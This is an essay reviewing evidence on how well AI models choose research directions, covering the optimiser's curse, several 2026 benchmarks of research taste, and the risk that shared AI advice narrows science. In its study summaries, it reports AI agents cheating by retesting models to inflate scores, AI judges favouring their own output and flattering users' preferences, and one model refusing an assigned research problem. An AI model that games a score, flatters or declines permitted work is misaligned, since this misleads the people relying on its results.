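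### Why the best-looking proposal tends to disappoint

The optimiser's curse arises because a high score can come from a good idea or from a judge's chance error in the idea's favour, and the top of a long list contains both kinds of score. A simple model gives its size.

Suppose that the true quality of proposals follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a judge's errors follow another with the same spread. The judge sees only the sum of the two, which has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of 20 proposals scores about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.6. How much of that is real depends on the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

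expected true quality = score × σq² / (σq² + σe²)

Here σq is the spread of quality and σe is the spread of the errors. When they are equal, half of the score reflects quality, so the winner's quality is about 1.3 above average.

| Proposals considered | Score of the best-looking one | Its true quality | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

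The larger search leads to more disappointment but still finds a better proposal. Someone who looks only at the gap between promise and result could easily make the mistake of dropping her best source. The assumption of equal spreads is fairly realistic. Cortes and Lawrence found almost exactly this split in individual reviewers' scores, provided that what reviewers agree on is true quality.

Suppose the researcher's AI chose direction A from 20 candidates, while she chose direction B from three. If both score their favourites in this way, A appears to lead by 1.4 points. She should halve both scores, which leaves A ahead by 0.7. She doesn't need to discount A further for the AI's larger pool, since the correction depends only on how reliable the scores are. The number of candidates does matter if she hears only that A came top, because coming top of 20 is better evidence than coming top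 of three.

A's lead depends on two assumptions she can't easily check. It disappears if the directions that occur to the AI are on average 0.7 points worse than those that occur to her. It also disappears if the AI's errors are three times as large as hers, because the best-looking of its 20 is then only 0.6 above average. Assuming a bell curve may also be too optimistic. If a judge occasionally makes enormous errors, and enormous successes are rarer, the winner of a very long search may have been chosen almost entirely because of an error.

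### Selection or closer scrutiny?

The optimiser's curse applies to the scores used to select ideas, so it doesn't directly explain why scores fell in the execution study. It seems to fit because an automatic ranker had picked the AI's ideas from thousands of candidates, whereas the human experts had presumably each considered only a few. But the scores that fell came from human reviewers, who had no part in that selection.

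Choosing the ranker's top proposal inflates the reviewers' scores only if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the ranker. In the example with 20 proposals, the ranker overrates its winner by 1.3 on average. If the reviewers' errors have the same spread as the ranker's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, the reviewers will overrate the winner by about 0.7 on average. If the errors are uncorrelated, the reviewers won't overrate the winner on average, so selection can't explain any of the fall.

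The ranker and the reviewers probably made some of the same errors, because both read descriptions of work that nobody had done. One AI idea proposed that native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who took on the idea replaced the native speakers with an automatic rating to save time and money. An ambitious plan like this could have impressed a language model for the same reason that it impressed the reviewer. Li and Chen also found a sign that AI judges can misread plans. In 10 of 26 pairs, an AI that saw only the text rated an untested AI rewrite above the version that the original researchers had carried out. Li and Chen did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so their result cannot show whether humans share that error. In their earlier study, Si and his co-authors had also found limits in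 how well language models can judge ideas, which suggests that the overlap between the ranker and the reviewers was far from complete.

Si and colleagues offer a different explanation. Reviewers of an untried idea often assumed that the method would work, and some said so. After execution, nearly all of them considered the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, weak experiments and high computing requirements. One AI idea for making a model more empathetic worked hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Six projects replaced human ratings with automatic ones, but this accounts for little of the fall in scores, since AI ideas still fell significantly more than human ideas when the team excluded those projects.

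Closer scrutiny can change scores, but the human ideas went through the same scrutiny and kept their scores on three of the four measures. For scrutiny to explain the difference, the AI's proposals must have had more faults that don't show in a written plan. This is plausible, because people who have run experiments know which steps tend to go wrong, and Si and colleagues found that the human experts were better at planning work that would fit into three months. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist.

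Both explanations may be true, since a ranker that cannot detect practical faults will not filter them out, and may even rank the ambitious plans that contain them more highly. Researchers could separate the two by carrying out a random sample of an AI's ideas alongside its top-ranked ones. If the random ideas' scores fell as much between the first review and the second, selection would not be the cause. If they fell much less, the ranker would be selecting ideas that reviewers overrate, and a person who found its top-ranked ideas convincing would have gained little independent evidence that they were good.

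## How good are current AI models at choosing research directions?

Experts rank untried ideas so poorly that an AI could be worth following even if it chose only slightly better. Until recently, we had little evidence of how well AI models choose research directions, because most tests measured whether they could write code or answer questions with known answers. Between August and November 2026, five teams published tests of research taste, with tasks ranging from comparing written proposals to picking the next experiment.

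The teams also had different standards for a good choice. Some compared a model's choice with experts' opinions or with what scientists went on to publish, while others ran the experiments and measured the results. An AI that copies experts' opinions will copy their mistakes, so only measured results can show that an AI chooses better than experts do. But measured results exist mainly for small choices, because someone has to do the research first.

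These findings may not stay true for long. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings described things older models could not do. Only three effects had grown stronger, and two of them affect advice about research. Models favor their own output when they act as judges, and their praise follows what the user already prefers. In the invented case, the first effect could make the AI overrate direction A, which it proposed, and the second could make it overrate direction B, which it knows the researcher prefers.

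### Judging written proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of the proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received scores from four of them, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

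At first, the researchers agreed so little that their opinions could hardly serve as a standard. When one of them preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other pair shared the preference only 53% of the time, and discussion didn't raise that figure, which was 49% afterwards. Strong confidence before the discussion wasn't a reliable guide either, as those judgements matched 59% of the time. Only judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion matched clearly more often than chance, at 68%, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

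One possible explanation is that discussion made people's confidence more accurate, because those who had misunderstood a proposal found out. According to Baig and colleagues, in 17% of the disagreements one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Discussion is less likely to settle those disagreements.

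For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 19 AI models agreed between 41% and 60% of the time, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreeing most often.

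That 60% is weak evidence of skill. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions, so Fable 5 may have a little real skill.

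The models also had biases that a person asking for advice could easily trigger. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, which is only about three pairs. If the researcher asks her AI what she should work on and then asks it to compare A and B, it may likewise judge them by how well they fit her question rather than by how good they are as projects.

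The comparison with humans is not quite fair to the models, because the researchers discussed the proposals before giving the preferences used as the standard, while each model answered alone. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, since they spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and an hour discussing them. Someone choosing how to spend three months would think for much longer, and more time might improve both the human judgements and the models' answers.

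A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a model with a perfect score would have learned only to predict the preferences of ten researchers, who may be wrong. In the experiment described earlier, experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods would work better.

Skill at other work doesn't seem to make a model good at choosing research directions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of practical tasks, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance at judging proposals. An earlier project, *TastyBench* (2025), found that models close to the best of their time were "quite bad" at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, though it cautioned that citations may be a poor measure of quality. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ho and colleagues in which AI judges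 rated unsound ideas as sound. An AI's opinion that one written proposal is better than another therefore deserves little weight at present, especially if the AI wrote one of them.

### Choosing a question and designing a study

An AI may be better at producing a good proposal than at recognising one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested this in political science. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times, after reading summaries of 22 papers chosen as examples of good taste. The papers were by James Snyder, Hall's PhD adviser and a leading scholar of American politics.

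Human and AI graders then compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. The human graders were PhD candidates who did not know Snyder's work well. For each pair, the graders judged which study design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about something important.

The models' designs improved suddenly. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost all leading models released from January 2026 on. Older models often suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which usually differ in other ways too. Newer models looked for natural experiments, in which some event divides similar people or places almost at random.

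This is a real advance, but it may not mean the models would produce better studies than Snyder. Some of his papers are decades old, and a summary may leave out details that make a design convincing. Snyder also had to find the data and complete the analysis, and nobody has done that for the models' designs. A natural experiment that looks excellent as a proposal can still fail because records are missing or the event was less random than it seemed.

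Graders considered most of the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore suspect that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in a field like politics, or that people may value a question partly because a human asked it. The second idea can't easily explain the result, because the graders did not know who had asked each question, though they may sometimes have guessed.

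The average result can also be informative when graders disagree about particular questions. Suppose that two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, but choose those pairs independently at random. They will agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), which is the agreement expected by chance given how often each prefers his questions. Their choices would still show that both found his questions better in general, but would be of little use to someone choosing between two particular questions, A and B.

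### Finding the problems and approaches that a field will pursue

Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and had them propose new research in four areas of computer science. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total. In their main test, Zhong and colleagues checked how closely the proposals matched papers that researchers published between January and August 2026, so the results didn't depend on graders' opinions.

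An AI judge compared each 2026 paper with the most similar proposals and recorded whether they shared a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan. Rare matches counted for more. The team then compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way to establish a human baseline. The models' proposals averaged 18% of that baseline.

Models found the same problems as people much more often than the same solutions. For example, some language models contain many specialised parts and load only a few at a time, which causes delays. One 2026 paper addressed this by retraining the component that picks the parts so that it would reuse those already loaded. One AI proposal for reducing the same delay left the model unchanged and involved trying to predict which parts it would need next. Another AI proposal matched the paper's approach.

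Human papers have the same pattern in machine learning systems, the largest of the four areas by number of 2026 papers.

| Compared with 2026 papers | Papers matched on problem | Papers matched on approach |
|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 7–12% | 0.8–1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1–2% | 0.1–0.2% |

Researchers working on the same problem rarely share an approach, because a problem usually has many possible solutions. Relative to the human level, Llama 4 Scout was only slightly worse at matching approaches than at matching problems. The models also had fewer chances to match, with 300 proposals in each set compared with more than 5,000 papers in this area. But when the team used as many proposals as papers for two of the models, their scores rose only a little and stayed well below the human level.

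These results seem to conflict with those of Hall and Myers, who found that models were good at designing studies and bad at choosing questions, but the two teams measured different things. A dull question about a popular problem can match a published paper without impressing a grader, who would still be impressed by a convincing study that nobody else had thought of. The kinds of design also differ. Political scientists have well-known standards for a credible study of cause and effect, and a model can apply them to many questions, whereas a new way to speed up a computer system often has to fit one particular problem. The teams also tested different models. Hall and Myers used the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Zhong and colleagues used mostly smaller or cheaper models and none of the leading laboratories' best.

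### Does matching human research show good taste?

Published papers show what researchers chose to do and managed to finish, and those choices depend on fashion, funding and equipment as well as on what is promising. A test that scores an AI's proposals against published papers would give it no credit for an excellent project that nobody else had considered. That would be a serious flaw in a test of whether to defer to AI, because researchers would gain little from an AI that only proposed what they were about to do anyway.

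Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing the source of each. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The proposals were nearly as well presented, but reviewers thought them much less likely to succeed (50 compared with 71).

Proposals that matched no paper scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that matched one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. This is plausible on average, but the evidence is thin. Overall ratings for the two groups were almost the same, at 38 and 39. Reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have made them more sceptical. They were also predicting success, which experts do badly.

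Comparing the models suggests even more strongly that matching and quality are different. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched human papers most often, yet reviewers gave them the lowest overall rating, 23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores but the highest rating, 47, close to the papers' 49. Reviewers expected its proposals to contribute more than the papers but succeed less often. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, so the ranking could change with a larger sample. Still, these results give no reason to trust a model more for predicting what scientists will publish.

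The reviewed papers also had an advantage unrelated to taste, because the researchers could drop ideas that failed, change their plans and publish only what worked. The AI proposals were untested first plans. A fairer comparison would use the plans that human researchers wrote before they started, including those they later abandoned. Si and colleagues made that kind of comparison in the execution study described earlier, although with a much older model.

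### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

The best evidence that an AI can outdo experts comes from the narrower task of choosing experiments for an assigned problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or expert chose an experiment, read the results and decided what to try next, while a separate AI did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

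The team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Each model attempted each problem six times, and its result was the average. Comparing the best human attempt with a model's average favours the humans, so a model that matches the standard is probably better than a typical expert.

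Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by how much computing experts and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert's final score took 40 hours of computing and a model matched it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost about $280 for the model and about $9,100 for an expert, including computing and salary.

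The interval is wide because there were only eight problems, and a model's efficiency could differ more than tenfold between them. Eight other problems might have given quite a different average. Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight used. The ratio can make a modest advantage look large, because progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt. A model that finishes only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

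Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. Both rates are fast enough that a researcher who formed her opinion of AI advice a year ago should check whether it still holds.

The problems were also easier to learn from than most research. Scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes, and everyone knew what counted as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts had the scoring method when they did the work. But one would expect a drop if part of the models' skill is responding to a clear score. Most researchers have no such score and must decide what counts as progress.

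An AI classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a new basic component. It judged that each one tuned a known method, combined several or modified one. The experts' solutions had no new basic components either. Of these, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. Careful combination may have suited these problems better than invention, or 40 hours of computing may be too little to develop something new.

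Experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Training the same AI system twice can give slightly different scores, because parts of the process are random. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A researcher who follows an AI's suggestions for experiments could add such checks herself with little extra work.

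The models could also predict results to some extent. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the results of earlier experiments in the same series, then asked them to predict each score. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation would allow. A researcher can check small predictions like these herself.

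### Choosing a direction when success is measurable

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared their results. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could try many methods within the 48-hour limit.

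For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop them. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. It also continued to work on tests the agents had not seen and on language models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team then tested whether it helps to have a human choose where to start. Thirty new runs each began with one of the human ideas, and in 30 others the agent chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on this kind of task.

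This result is less significant than it sounds for someone deciding whether to defer, because people had already chosen the behaviour to fix and the tests that defined success. The agents chose only a method. Agents that began with a human idea were also free to drop it after a fair trial, and both groups could read the same research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique from an earlier paper, and the starting idea makes little difference if most runs end up with the same method.

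The agents' ability to try many methods probably mattered more than the quality of their first one. They took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so their early proposals were generally no better. Chen and colleagues also point out that the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and that the AI's score was the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. A researcher with three months can't try 150 directions. If she has to pick one before seeing any results, the experiment gives her little reason to prefer the AI's idea to a good human one.

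Selection can also lead an AI to exploit luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had retested the same model to try to get a higher score. This rarely worked, and none of the final methods came from cheating. But retesting like this is the simplest form of the optimiser's curse, and in a field without separate tests, nobody would have noticed that the higher scores were due to luck.

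The same approach showed some promise on a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. The best set brought the model to 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but the agent again had a score to aim for. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research that people find hard to evaluate.

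### Inventing methods and doing everyday research work

Inventing a method is harder than combining known ones, and there is less evidence about how well AI models do it. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify the 540 solutions and about 1,600 experiments from the models' most efficient attempts, including experiments that failed. It found no invented method in either set.

Models can produce more unusual ideas when required to. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that could use a method only if an AI judge rated it new enough. One worked on sycophancy and the other on power seeking, where a model takes harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. The new methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the scores the agents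 were trying to raise. On a separate test of behaviour, the new method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

Two kinds of behaviour are too few to show whether novelty usually helps, and an AI decided what counted as new. A researcher can probably get more unusual directions by asking her AI for them, but she has no reason yet to expect them to be better.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, even the newest, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which fits the growing self-preference that Queen and Zou found. This preference makes an AI a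 poor judge of whether its own research direction has failed.

### Evidence for each kind of decision

An AI that proposes direction A implies that A's question is worth three months, that the approach could work, and that certain experiments should come first. The evidence supports relying on the AI most for its choice of experiments, provided that their results arrive quickly and are clear. There is much less support for relying on its judgment that A's question is better than B's, which is the main thing the researcher has to decide.

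| Decision | Best recent evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two written proposals is better? | The best model matched researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with about 77% for other researchers (Baig and colleagues) | Researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and nobody carried the proposals out |
| Which question is worth studying? | Graders found most models' questions less valuable than a leading scholar's (Hall and Myers) | Human graders did not agree about which questions were better |
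| How should a study answer a given question? | Graders preferred the designs of almost all leading 2026 models to the scholar's published designs (Hall and Myers) | Nobody carried out the models' designs |
| Which approach suits a known problem? | Few AI proposals matched published approaches, and reviewers expected them to succeed less often (Zhong and colleagues) | Matching is a poor measure of quality, and the test left out the leading laboratories' best models |
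| Which experiment should come next? | The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (Jaffe and Sherburn) | There were only eight problems, all with quick and clear scores |
| Which method will raise a measurable score? | Agents did as well with their own starting ideas as with human ones (Chen and colleagues) | Agents could try many methods and drop the ideas they started with |
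| What new method would work? | None of 540 solutions by AI models contained an invented method (Jaffe and Sherburn) | The experts invented nothing either, and the problems may not have required it |
| Is a finished piece of work good enough? | None of six models met an employer's standard on any task (Hong) | The tasks came from one organisation |

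## What happens to a field when many researchers follow the same AI?

A researcher can have good reasons to follow her AI's advice and still add to a problem for her field. If thousands of people ask the same system what to work on, it may recommend the same direction to all of them. Each may be right to think that direction is the best one, but if they all follow it, nobody tries the alternatives. Philosophers of science studied this conflict between what is reasonable for each researcher and what is good for the field long before language models could suggest research problems.

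### Why a field gains by spreading its bets

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more likely to work, or build models by guesswork. The chemists are all rational, so they all choose crystallography, and they still haven't solved the problem.

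Each extra laboratory on a direction usually adds less than the one before. In one of Kitcher's formulas, the chance that a direction succeeds with n laboratories is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the limit that the chance approaches as laboratories are added, and k determines how quickly it gets there. Suppose a field has 20 laboratories, p is 50% for direction A and 30% for direction B, k is 0.2 for both, and at most one of the directions can work.

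| Laboratories on A | Laboratories on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49% |
| 19 | 1 | 54% |
| 15 | 5 | 66% |
| 11 | 9 | 70% |
| 0 | 20 | 29% |

A laboratory working alone would have a 9% chance with A and a 5% chance with B, so anyone who compares only the merits of the two directions will pick A. But if 19 laboratories are already on A, the twentieth adds only 0.2 percentage points by joining them, but 5.4 by starting on B.

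A field sometimes does better by concentrating its laboratories on one direction. If this field has three laboratories or fewer, it should put them all on A. If a direction needs a critical mass of people before it produces anything, one laboratory working alone may achieve nothing.

Kitcher also separates believing a theory from pursuing it. All 20 laboratories can agree that A is more promising while nine of them work on B. He gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they persisted, even if they were unreasonable to do so.

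Ambition can also help spread researchers across directions. If the laboratories on the successful direction have equal chances of winning a prize, some will leave a crowded direction for a less crowded one. In the example, they would settle at 14 on A and six on B, which gives the field a 68% chance of success, close to the best possible. Michael Strevens similarly argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science's custom of rewarding only the first discoverer helps to spread scientists efficiently across research programmes.

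This works only if scientists know what their competitors are doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with equal rewards. When the scientists could see only their nearer colleagues' choices, most of them crowded into the easier project. When they could see only the very nearest, nobody chose the harder one. Private advice from an AI could make real fields more like this, because a researcher who receives a direction in a chat cannot see how many others received the same one that week.

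### When a field settles too early

Kitcher's chemists knew the odds, but real scientists have to learn them, partly from one another. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example in which four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think the new treatment is probably better test it. It is better, but each test has a 40% chance of suggesting otherwise, so both tests mislead 16% of the time. When that happens and everyone hears both results, even the most optimistic researcher drops to 46%, and nobody tests the treatment again. If she had heard only her own result, she would have dropped only to 56% and run another test.

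Zollman then simulated small groups of such researchers. Groups where everyone saw all the results learned fastest, but they abandoned the better treatment more often than groups where each member saw only two neighbours' results. Adding one member whose results everyone could see also made a group less reliable. An AI that gives a whole field the same reading of the latest results might have a similar effect, though it would be passing on other people's results rather than its own.

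*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model with other settings. Sharing less helped only when there were few researchers, each round brought little data, and the options were almost equally good, as in Zollman's model, where the treatments had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. When learning was easier, sharing less just slowed everyone down. Choosing between research directions may well be hard enough for sharing less to help, since results are few and slow, but nobody has shown that it is.

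*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates AI advice to a scientific community. Coordinating around an AI's recommendations sped up early progress but made the community settle too soon. When the simulated scientists had narrow specialisms, the community still ended up slightly better off, because the AI filled gaps they left. When their specialisms were broad, the early gains often turned into losses.

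Philosophers and computer scientists have had a similar debate about hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that employers can end up worse off when they all use the same algorithm to screen applicants, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues in response that a single algorithm could match or beat many separate ones if it pooled all their information. Pooling would help researchers estimate the odds, but it wouldn't solve Kitcher's problem, because his chemists go wrong even with perfect estimates. To solve it, the AI would have to give different people different advice. For example, if it knew what all 20 laboratories were doing, it could advise nine of them to choose B.

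### Do AI models suggest the same ideas?

These arguments matter only if AI models give many people similar advice. The largest test so far is a survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The team took puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing those of the preprint authors. It then asked each author to rate five AI hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

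Ordinary chat models produced similar hypotheses for the same puzzle. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced more varied ones. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between the reasoning models' hypotheses and the human authors' hypotheses.

Every model proposed fewer null hypotheses than the authors did. A null hypothesis here predicts that an expected effect doesn't exist, for example that a certain gene doesn't influence a disease. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and for 90.6% of those papers, no model did. One likely reason is that journals seldom publish negative results, so few appear in the models' training data. A researcher who picks from an AI's list would therefore tend to miss this kind of project, whichever model they used.

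The scientists' own preferences could narrow the choice further. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses similar to their own, and rated these as more feasible and more probable but less novel. Their willingness was also about two and a half times as strongly related to a hypothesis's probability of being true as to its novelty. Bao and colleagues suggest a field could narrow in this way even if its AI models offered varied ideas. However, the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, and they only said which ones they would pursue. Favouring familiar work may also make sense for someone who already has the equipment for it.

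A second comparison, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), found much less variety. For each of 11,683 papers in machine learning and natural science, the researchers worked out which four to eight earlier papers had probably inspired it. They gave summaries of the earlier papers to nine models, asked for a new idea, and had one of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, classify both the human and the AI ideas.

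| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12% | 47–64% |
| Main method is to combine or unify approaches | 5% | 23–39% |

The human authors more often changed one specific thing. In a closer analysis of two models, replacing a component was the main step in 9% of human ideas but only 1% of the models'. When those two models, which came from different companies, worked from the same papers, their ideas resembled each other more than either's resembled the human idea. Combining known facts is a good way to do science, as the co-scientist did with the phage satellites, but a field that did little else would neglect other kinds of work.

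The task may have exaggerated the difference, because the models had to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. But the models still preferred such ideas when the prompt was worded differently. The comparison also included only human ideas that had been published in selective venues.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on how reasoning affects the variety of ideas. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan switched on extended reasoning in two models, both models' ideas became more uniform. In one model, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 50% to 71%. Some of the conflict is probably due to different measures, since Bao and colleagues measured how far apart hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen, Zhao and Cohan classified the kind of step each idea took. Ten proposals to combine ten different pairs of methods would look varied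 on the first measure and identical on the second. Neither study covered the strongest current models, so it would be unwise to assume that reasoning has solved the problem.

### Can researchers make an AI's suggestions more varied?

Near-identical suggestions can appear even in a small group of researchers. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a pilot study in which an AI generated one direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. Some of the directions were near-copies of one another, but the directions also suited the researchers they were meant for better than they suited others. Forcing them to differ more can weaken that fit, and even the most distinctive direction is of little use to a researcher who can't carry it out.

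Filtering for novelty helps less than one might expect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that the usual filters score one idea at a time against past work, so a thousand proposals could all pass as new and still be variations on a handful of templates. AI models are also unreliable judges of novelty. In Bao and colleagues' tests, AI judges rated AI hypotheses as clearly more novel than the authors' own, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at no more than 0.35. Asking for novelty can still change what an AI tries. It did so for the agents working on sycophancy, nearly all of which otherwise settled on one technique.

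Using several different models may be more promising. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) let six agents running on three companies' models choose their own directions on questions from published papers. The agents rediscovered 63% of the papers' findings on average, compared with 14% to 21% for systems with more central control. A supervising agent made each one stick with its chosen direction for a minimum time, much as stubborn researchers in Zollman's later models keep an option under study. Without the supervisor and a routine for periodic self-assessment, the score on one question fell from 76% to 58%, still far above the other systems' scores. The systems also differed in other ways, so the independent choices may not be the cause of the better results.

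### Are scientists' topics already narrowing?

Bao and colleagues also analysed the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no negative statement, such as "we found no effect", had been falling but rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where more research involves AI. The average topic in both fields shifted faster after the release, and the spread of topics in medicine widened briefly and then shrank.

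These measured trends do not show that AI caused the change. The team could not tell which authors had asked an AI for ideas, and medical topics changed for other reasons in those years, including the end of the rush of Covid research. The team did rule out AI polishing as a simple explanation, because the share of negative statements stayed the same when a language model polished abstracts from 2019. In the paper's simulation, knowledge grows most at a moderate level of AI use. That result follows from assuming that AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike, and Bao and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

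The most widely reported evidence of narrowing is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which later appeared in *Nature*. Its analysis of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than other research. But scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities*. This looks like Kitcher's conflict, though scientists who take up AI may already have been more productive.

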